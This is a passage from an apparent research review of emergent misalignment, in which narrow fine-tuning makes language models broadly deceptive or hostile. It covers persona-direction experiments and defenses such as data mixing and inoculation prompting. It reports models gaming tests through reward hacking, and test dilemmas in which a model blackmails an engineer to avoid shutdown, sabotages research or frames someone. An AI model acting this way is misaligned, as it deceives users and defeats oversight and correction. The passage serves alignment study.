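| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Hostility to human control | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 | 0.65 |
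| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.59 |

The benign data caused almost no harmful shift, so the content of the bad answers caused the shift, rather than fine-tuning itself. Falsehoods, abuse, discrimination and hostility to human control rose and fell together most closely, while deception and help with weapons followed the others least. Even the correlations for these two are not negligible, because eight unrelated behaviors with equal variances would each correlate at about 0.35 with their own average.

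A single shared dimension accounted for 77.5 percent of the variation in the shifts. This is the closest that research on language models comes to the correlated plasticities that Sheehy and Laskowski describe in animals, because it compares how much different models change. One mechanism could link the behaviors, such as the persona directions that some researchers have found inside models. But the shared dimension could also appear if separate mechanisms govern the behaviors, because if the same training alters one model more than another, all eight behaviors will shift more in that model. The models did differ in how much they changed, with average shifts ranging from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B.

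Domingues and colleagues used a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and it left a large part of Qwen3.8-27B untouched. The model may have been resistant to the harm, or the training may barely have affected it. At the other extreme, Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence. Both models contribute to the shared dimension for reasons that may have little to do with links between behaviors.

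Comparing fine-tuned models with the same overall score gives better evidence on whether the behaviors can move separately. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of models with exactly the same rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. In 68 percent of these pairs, at least one of the eight behaviors differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference was most often in deception. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions, so the original finding doesn't carry over to these models by that measure, but the training still shifted discrimination by 0.18.

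In Google's Gemma-4-31B, deception appears to have shifted almost alone. It shifted by 0.43, and no other behavior shifted by more than 0.07. Part of that contrast comes from the scale. The model already deceived in 70 percent of its scored answers before fine-tuning, so a modest rise covered much of the remaining distance to 100 percent. In percentage points, deception still moved most, but it stood out far less, rising by about 12 points while hostility to human control rose by about 7.

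Measurement error may also make deception and help with weapons look more independent than they are. Two other language models graded the answers, and they agreed least with a human grader on these two behaviors. Help with weapons also changed so little that there was little variation to correlate with other behaviors. Each of the 104 combinations came from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the pattern would change if the researchers repeated the training.

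The studies disagree most about refusal of harmful requests. Refusal largely persisted in GPT-4o after training on insecure code and in all five models given warmth training, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong change after training on risky financial advice. Domingues and colleagues found that dangerous content increased by 0.18 on average, mostly because of two models. The shift was 0.64 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.28 in Llama-3.3-70B, but at most about 0.1 in five of the other six.

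The effects of training a model on refusal spread to other areas, though unevenly. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or general safety, and then measured refusals in seven areas. Refusals could also fall in untrained areas, such as bias, and they fell further after training on safety than after training on cybersecurity.

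## Do the shifts run through a shared mechanism, and where does it come from?

Researchers cannot tell from correlated shifts alone whether one mechanism or several are responsible. To find out, they change a model's internal activity and observe which behaviors change, much as biologists did when they implanted testosterone in juncos.

### Finding and testing a persona direction

A language model consists of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment in a text. In one model with 14 billion weights, the list has 5,120 numbers. A direction is a pattern across this list, and a persona direction is one that tracks what kind of character the model is portraying.

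Researchers find persona directions by comparing a model's activity under two conditions. They can give the model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and see which patterns became stronger. They can also find a direction without fine-tuning, by describing the speaker in two ways, such as reckless and cautious, and subtracting the average activity under one description from the average under the other.

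A direction found this way might accompany a behavior without causing it, so researchers test it by adding or removing it while the model runs. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with activity of (5, 5) at some word and a persona direction of (0.6, 0.8). The activity along the direction is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8, or 7. Subtracting 7 times the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no activity along the direction. Adding twice the direction to the original activity gives (6.2, 6.6) and raises the activity along the direction to 9.

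If adding the direction makes an ordinary model misaligned, the direction is enough to produce the behavior. If removing it prevents the behavior, the model needs the direction to behave that way. Any large disturbance can damage a model's answers, so researchers repeat the test with random directions as controls, like the empty tubes in the junco experiment.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a second network to break GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on nine sets of bad code or bad advice, and took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activity and kept the ten features that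 most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made 57 percent of the original model's answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The rise in this feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The rise was already visible when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers in tests.

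These results support a shared mechanism, though several related features, each affecting several behaviors, explain them better than a single feature does. Adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts in 54 percent of the relevant tests but caused no factual errors. Adding a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors in 22 percent of tests. Different training sets also strengthened different features, and no single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviors as any fine-tuned model.

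Wang and colleagues also reversed the shift with a little further training. After 120 examples of secure code, the share of misaligned answers from the insecure-code model fell from 17.7 to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. Health advice probably would not correct hostile answers on other subjects unless the two had something in common inside the model. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the coding habit and the hostile answers were partly separable.

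### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues found their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead identified a persona subspace, a set of several directions, before any training on bad advice. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had already had its ordinary training as an assistant.

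Nadaf had the model write a reply under a neutral description, then fed that reply back to it twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Because the reply was identical both times, the difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this with twelve pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and sports) and kept the four strongest directions in each domain.

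The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by less than 0.001. A subspace for writing style was even more similar across domains (0.80), so the persona subspace might really have been about tone. But about 82 percent of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and separately added it to the model that had never received that fine-tuning:

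| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Same fine-tuning, persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same fine-tuning, random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added in increasing doses | 0.0% to 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random direction added in the same doses | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the subspace can cause broad misalignment and that, in this model, misalignment does not form without it. The highest dose made the model more misaligned than fine-tuning did, so it may have produced activity that training never would. Testosterone implants have the same problem. The next dose down still produced 19.8 percent misalignment.

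Removing the subspace after fine-tuning was much less effective, eliminating only about 36 percent of the misalignment (confidence interval 17 to 52 percent). Either fine-tuning had created other routes to the same behavior, or removing the subspace only at that stage was too weak to block it.

Removing the subspace during training also eliminated the narrow behavior the training was meant to produce. In Nadaf's experiment, the score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. We would expect this under pleiotropy, because disabling a gene that affects two traits changes both.

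The persona subspace is more like a shared hormone than a shared gene. Training changes a model's weights, as selection changes genes, and the subspace is a pattern in the activity those weights produce. Nadaf also tried preventing the weights from changing along the subspace, but this had no effect on misalignment (26.6 percent, against 26.7 without the restriction). Training evidently reached the same activity through other weights. As with hormones, a shared pattern of activity does not prove that two behaviors must always change together.

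The loss of the narrow behavior is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nadaf scored the narrow behavior and the broad misalignment from the same rating of how well-meaning an answer was, so anything that made all answers well-meaning would push both scores to zero. Reckless advice about money may also not be a separate trait from general recklessness, in which case Beekman and Jordan's complaint that some syndromes in animal studies are one behavior measured several times could apply here. Nadaf also did not test whether the altered model could still portray a bad character on request, so the removal might have taken away its ability to represent characters altogether, not just its tendency to become a bad one.

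All of Nadaf's results come from one model, which is small by the standards of 2026, but a study of a still smaller model supports the same conclusion. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then looked for the attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that contributed most to each copy's misalignment. Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three copies. Even one such overlap would almost never occur by chance.

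Restoring each copy's top five heads to their original activity reduced misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial copy, from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports copy and from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical copy. Each figure is based on 144 answers to only nine prompts. Restoring random heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. Together with Nadaf's experiment, these results make a shared mechanism likely in these Qwen models. But some misalignment remained, especially in the medical copy, which suggests that other parts of the network also contribute.

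### Why predicting text might bundle traits

Pretraining is a language model's nearest equivalent of selection for a combination of traits. It rewards accurate prediction of text, most of it by or about people. If certain traits tend to occur together in authors and characters, a model that learns these patterns will predict the text better.

For example, suppose half the characters in a collection of stories are cruel, and that cruel characters lie at 80 percent of their opportunities while kind ones lie at 20 percent. A model that ignores cruelty can do no better than predict a 50 percent chance of lying at each opportunity, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Using cruelty to predict lying reduces this to 0.72 bits, so pretraining would favor a model that does so, as correlational selection favors animals with matching traits.

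Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a general account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Like Evans, they reason that writing insecure code and wanting to harm people go together because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other."

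Such evidence could build up quickly. Suppose the model's predictions initially imply odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to slip a security flaw into its code. The odds become 99 to 10 after one example, 99 to 100 after two and 99 to 1,000 after three. If the user has asked for insecure code, as in the teaching version of the experiment, either kind of assistant would supply it, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but changes that lower the loss could have a similar effect.

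Marks and colleagues cite a model that was fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds and then also said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. Old bird names and old political facts have little in common except that the same authors wrote them, so this result is better evidence that models learn associations from text than another case of bad behavior leading to more bad behavior would be.

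If text is the source, the mechanism should appear during pretraining, before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for persona directions at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The earliest directions were only loosely similar to the final ones, but adding them to the finished assistant still changed its behavior. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

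This partly answers Nadaf's open question of whether pretraining or assistant training produced the persona subspace. Persona directions clearly can arise in pretraining. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits one at a time, so they did not show that pretraining links one trait to another or that emergent misalignment uses the same directions.

Two experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that assistant training is not the main source. After fine-tuning on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when training rewarded it for wrong answers without showing it any to imitate. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". A reward score contains little information about how a villain behaves, so the model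 probably had that information already.

Nadaf's evidence on this point is mixed. If training examples serve as evidence about an author, the same amount of bad advice should be more convincing when it covers several domains. Spreading it over four domains gave 26.9 percent misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4 percent for single domains, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The persona selection model also predicts that insecure code for teaching should do less harm than insecure code secretly given to a novice. Nadaf's measurement of the first training step slightly supported this prediction, but after full training the teaching versions gave at least as many misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0 percent) as the others (1.8 to 5.2 percent).

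Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the persona selection model explains. They warn that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than patterns that arise later, which would make the evidence for the model look stronger than it is. The model is also hard to refute, because almost any set of behaviors could belong to some character, and Marks and colleagues attribute many of the errors that no human would make to the language model's limited ability to portray a character.

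A model can learn that two traits usually occur together and still be able to separate them. Fiction contains honest villains and charming liars, and a model that could not represent them would predict those stories badly. Pretraining should therefore teach a model to expect cruelty and dishonesty together while leaving it able to separate them when the text calls for it. This would explain why a model trained on insecure code gives hostile answers by default, but not a mechanism that makes the two behaviors impossible to separate.

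### Stories about villains

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text that persona features come from. They repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

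Vetter and colleagues then searched one million web pages for those that most strongly activated 23 of the harmful features. Many described villains, manipulation or domination. Others had no common subject but shared a mocking or cynical tone. The pages came from a public collection of material similar to the four models' pretraining data, which their developers have not published. The search therefore could not identify the text that created the features.

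If such pages created the features, training on them might activate the features again and make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues converted pages into replies with matching user prompts and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The most misaligned of these gave misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time and was incoherent 32 percent of the time. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same pages led to up to 10.8 percent misaligned answers, with little incoherence. Questions and answers based on random pages had a smaller effect, so the content of the pages mattered as well as the question-and-answer form.

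The failure of the human-written pages is only weak evidence against an origin in pretraining, because a story about a villain is evidence about the villain rather than the assistant that recites it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that examples written as an assistant's answers do this more efficiently. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

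A better test is to change the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This shows that pretraining text can affect an assistant's character, but not that it determines which traits go together.

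### Damage, distance and disbelief

Fine-tuning might damage a model's ability to portray characters rather than make it select a bad one. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) call this persona-model collapse. They asked four models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and to answer a questionnaire on moral values ten times as each character.

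After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme answers more often. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent after training on insecure code, and to 48 percent after training on secure code. The characters' answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 percent after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code, so most of this loss also occurred without harmful content.

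Their best evidence against a simple change of character is that most of the misaligned models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly, while the original models rated both low when playing toxic characters. The evidence from inside the models is weaker. In one large Qwen model, activity for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, but the difference from secure code was about 7 percentage points in the last layer and only 0.5 points on average across all layers. Each version was trained only once.

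Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and the selection of a darker character can occur together. But if collapse were the main cause, it would be surprising that 120 examples of secure code restore good behavior, unless the damage was slight or easy to repair. Nobody has reported whether this retraining also restores the variety and consistency of the characters a model can play.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject talk of personas more firmly and attribute the shift to how similar prompts are to the training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure the distance between each of 822 user prompts and the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the examples tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data.

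Li and colleagues grouped prompts by distance and averaged the harm scores within each group, so the relationship may be weaker for individual prompts than for the group averages. If each group contained 20 prompts, a correlation of about −0.23 between individual prompts would be enough to produce −0.73. They also reported the layer that gave the best result for each model, although they found the same pattern in many layers.

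The form of the examples mattered too. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. This helps explain why Vetter and colleagues' web pages had so little effect.

Li and colleagues also found evidence against a universal direction for misalignment. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction they found after training on medical advice was similar to the one for financial advice (0.77) but unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3 percent.

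This seems to contradict Nadaf, who found that code shared a persona subspace with three kinds of advice, but the methods differ. Nadaf kept the text identical and varied only the description of the speaker. Li and colleagues took their directions from models trained on different kinds of text, so those directions may also reflect the difference between code and prose. Even so, we clearly can't assume that a direction that works in one fine-tuned model will work in another.

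Li and colleagues also argue against personas from a test in which they told models to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harm was close to zero (−0.08), but correlations varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 under the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Google's Gemma-3-27B it was +0.69 under the instruction and −0.84 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and an evil instruction can therefore have different effects, though not in every model.

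Distance from the training data explains which prompts get harmful answers better than it explains why the answers are harmful. A model trained on insecure code could have given careless or incompetent answers to prompts resembling its training data, instead of hostile ones. The distance explanation is also compatible with the persona explanation, since a prompt that resembles the training examples might activate a bad persona more strongly. Li and colleagues' results are, however, evidence against a complete change of character that affects every conversation equally.

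A third possibility is that misalignment comes from training a model to assert what its internal activity marks as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4 percent after training on slightly wrong solutions to over 60 percent after training on the most absurd ones.

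They also taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways. Some training examples came from a model instructed to assert the false version, and others from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The story-based examples caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and they left the trained model with less belief in the true version. Yet persona directions responded about equally to both sets, which indicated that the examples were false but did not predict how much misalignment the examples would cause.

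The persona selection model could explain part of this result, because people who knowingly assert falsehoods are liars, and liars have other bad traits. But if so, the persona directions should have distinguished the two sets of examples. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made that comparison by running the examples through the original model, so the fine-tuned models might still have shown a difference. The two sets also differed in wording, so either belief or some feature of the text could be responsible for the result.

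### Why agreement between models does not settle the origin

Researchers have found persona features or directions in models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and several research groups. These models learned from similar text, since most pretraining data comes from the web, so the findings don't show that every language model must have this structure. If cruelty and dishonesty go together in that text, each model could learn the association separately, even if nothing about how models work required it. The field crickets posed the same problem, because similar selection could also have produced the pattern they shared.

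Fine-tuned copies of one model are even less independent. Haseeb and Tahir's three copies began with identical weights, so the attention heads they share show that fine-tuning reused parts of the original model but don't explain why the original had those parts. Most of the training sets are also related. Vetter and colleagues point out that all the data sets known to cause emergent misalignment through fine-tuning were written by language models, whose tendencies come from the same web text.

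To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change which traits occur together in pretraining. Nadaf proposes weakening the association between an author's behavior in one domain and in others, but has not tried it. Researchers could, for example, pretrain one model on stories in which cruel characters usually lie and another on stories in which they lie no more often than other characters, with equal amounts of cruelty and lying in both sets. They would then fine-tune both models on the same cruel replies. If only the first model began to lie, the association would have come from the text. If both lied equally, the cause would more likely be how such models learn. The models could be small, since emergent misalignment has appeared in some with fewer than a billion weights.

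## Can training separate the behaviors, and at what cost?

If two behaviors in a language model were absolutely linked, no training could change one without changing the other. If they only change together by default, some training should separate them, perhaps with drawbacks. Breeders test a genetic correlation in the same way, by selecting against it. The experiments on persona features gave mixed results. Blocking the persona subspace during training eliminated the narrow bad behavior along with the broad harm, whereas OpenAI's retraining on good health advice removed the hostile answers but left some of the insecure coding.

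A default can look like a constraint until someone trains against it. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, *u* and *v*, which both start at zero. Raising *u* makes advice worse on every subject, and raising *v* makes only medical advice worse:

medical harm = 2*u* + *v*

harm on other subjects = 2*u*.

Each step of training on bad medical advice changes *u* twice as much as *v*, because *u* has twice the effect on medical harm. By the time medical harm reaches 1, *u* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.2, so harm on other subjects has reached 0.8. A purely medical solution exists (*u* = 0, *v* = 1), but it is 2.2 times as far from the starting point and fits the medical examples no better. If good advice on other subjects is added to the training data, harm on those subjects raises the loss, and only the purely medical solution fits all the examples.

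Real models seem to have a similar default. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned on one subject, and that the general solution is more stable. A penalty for drifting from the original model suppressed the general misalignment, but the misalignment spread once training continued briefly without the penalty.

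### Permission to cheat

A model that learns from rewards may score well without doing the task, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that this behavior, called reward hacking, can lead to emergent misalignment in a realistic training setup. As Dubiński and colleagues describe the study, models that learned to hack also misbehaved in chat-like tests and in agentic ones, where a model acts on its own with tools. Later safety training eliminated the misbehavior in the chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some agentic ones.

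MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that the bad behavior, such as hacking, is acceptable. This reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. The tests did not repeat the permission, so the models were not simply following a different instruction. Anthropic has since begun using the technique to train Claude, its main language model.

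This result is evidence against a fixed link between hacking and general misbehavior. Training still rewarded the hack, so if the two always had to increase together, permission to hack would have made no difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn in pretraining to associate hacking with misalignment, and that permission interrupts the association. This explanation is consistent with the persona selection model, since a well-meaning assistant might take a shortcut that the user has allowed.

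However, the permission can become a cue that brings the misbehavior back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly. When they repeated that instruction but asked the trained model unrelated questions, 21.6 percent of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4 to 3.1 percent when the training examples included written reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing, which may be why inoculation worked comparatively well for them.

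A cue can trigger the behavior even if it contradicts the original instruction. In another experiment, a small part of GPT-4.1's training data consisted of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time when questions used the same format as those examples. After training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, most copies of the model almost never identified themselves as Hitler without that instruction. They did so nearly every time when the instruction was restored, and often when they were told never to adopt unexpected characters.

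Inoculation separates a trained behavior from general misbehavior in most situations, but it does less to separate the behaviors from one another. When the cue returns, the model again gives misaligned answers on many subjects at once.

### Defenses during training

Kaczér and colleagues tested separation more directly by measuring harm both in the subject a model trained on and elsewhere. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Each data set supplied 5,400 training examples. They compared five kinds of defense:

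- A drift penalty adds to the loss whenever the model's predictions differ from those of the original model. The total is the loss on the examples plus a constant times the difference in predictions.
- An activity penalty does the same for differences in the model's internal activity.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" persona direction to the activity during training and takes it away afterward. Because the direction already supplies the malice that fits the examples, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
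- Inoculation tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- Mixing adds ordinary, harmless conversations equal to 5 percent of the training data. In the selected version, these are replies that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than the original model does, excluding refusals.

The table shows the smaller model's results, averaged over the four data sets. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent.

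| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activity penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Mixing, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Mixing, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

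Selected mixing, which added only about 270 examples, nearly eliminated the general harm and left the trained harm intact. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming hostile on other subjects. Even mixing in randomly chosen conversations removed most of the general harm.

Other defenses were less effective at reducing general harm while preserving harm in the trained subject. The drift penalty and preventive steering also reduced harm in the trained subject, by 46 and 36 percent respectively. Inoculation preserved nearly all of the harm in the trained subject but reduced general harm by only about 40 percent. In the larger model, it reduced general harm more but also suppressed the trained behavior.

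A defense may also stop a model from learning harmless things. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the usual symbols exchange meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Models with ordinary fine-tuning solved 30 to 38 percent of these problems. With the drift penalty they solved at most 1 percent, because the penalty discourages the change that the task requires. None of the other defenses had this effect. The drift penalty did not lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where models scored 45 percent with it and 42 percent without it.

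Preventive steering failed in a different setting, when a 3-billion-weight model learned school mathematics from rewards. With no defense, the model's accuracy rose from 66 to 91 percent. With steering at the strength used in the main experiments, it fell to 38 percent. Adding an evil direction may do little damage when a model copies supplied answers, but a model trained with rewards has to produce good answers itself while the direction is active. Mixing and inoculation allowed normal learning, with accuracies of 91 to 94 percent.

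These losses seem to come from particular methods rather than from separating the behaviors, much as the costs of plasticity in animals differ from the costs of the traits it produces. If separation itself caused the losses, selected mixing should have done more damage. That method does require a developer to train some misaligned models first and score the candidate conversations, but only once. The comparison is limited because most of the scores come from a single training run and the models are small by current standards.

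Mixing may also confine the harm to the wrong kind of prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent when the prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, although the questions had nothing to do with programming. Training had tied the harm to the format of the answer rather than to the subject of code. Dubiński and colleagues warn that Kaczér and colleagues' mixing could have done the same, in which case the 1.0 percent in the table understates the harm that remains.

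### Changing the schedule but not the data

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to avoid broad harm simply by adjusting how training proceeds. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. In some runs the steps shrank smoothly, and in others they grew and shrank in cycles.

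A successful schedule would produce a model that learned the financial examples at least as well as another model but behaved better elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score (from 0 to 100). The largest gap in alignment scores was 4.1 points on 200 general questions and 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful subjects. The average scores were only 34 and 18, so a badly behaved model would still behave badly after gains of that size. Picking the largest gap among many pairs also favors lucky results. On a set of 24 questions, the largest gap was 16 points, but it shrank steadily as the researchers used more questions.

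The better a run fitted the financial examples, the worse the model tended to behave elsewhere. The correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.51 on the general questions and 0.84 on the harmful subjects. In the two-number example above, a different schedule would likewise change how quickly *u* and *v* moved, but the medical examples would still push them in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested schedules with only one model and one data set, so a narrow solution may exist even though they did not find one. Kaczér and colleagues reached narrow solutions in a closely related model by adding data. Together, the two studies suggest that changing the training data can weaken the link between the behaviors, but that changing how a model learns from the data has little effect on it.

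### When developers want the carryover

Good behavior often doesn't spread as easily as bad behavior seems to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these, a model working on its own has a strong goal and a chance to pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down, sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime.

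They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehavior in the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new replies under extra instructions, such as to be transparent and oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. The new replies more often explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and misbehavior fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

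Training on dilemmas like the test improved test results but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can keep a problem from showing up on the test without doing much to solve it.

Examples less similar to the tests worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to decide whether to misbehave. Three million tokens (words or fragments of words) of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests, and the model trained on advice did best in the audits.

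The advice worked because of its reasoning, not just its ethical subject matter. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each reply to better match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehavior fell only from 22 percent to 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one set of experiments, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories mattered. Some showed an AI handling criticism calmly or setting healthy boundaries, but any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

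Anthropic's released models show the same contrast between training on scenarios close to the test and broader training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models also differed in other ways.

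Anthropic's results since then have not always been better. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not a measured rate, but Lindsey works at Anthropic, which has tried hard to make good behavior spread.

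Some attempts have succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in conversational audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent worked on one problem at a time, so this mainly shows that a method for reducing one behavior can work on new tests and models. It is weaker evidence that reducing one behavior, such as deception, also reduces another, such as sycophancy.

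### What makes training spread

Similarity between the training prompts and later prompts explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on prompts before and after fine-tuning. The more a prompt's original activity overlapped with that of the training prompts, the more similarly the two changed. This overlap explained about 84 percent of the variation in how similar the changes were in one of the two layers they examined, but only about 26 percent in the other. But similarity cannot explain why a small amount of ethical advice did more than a large amount of training on material close to the test.

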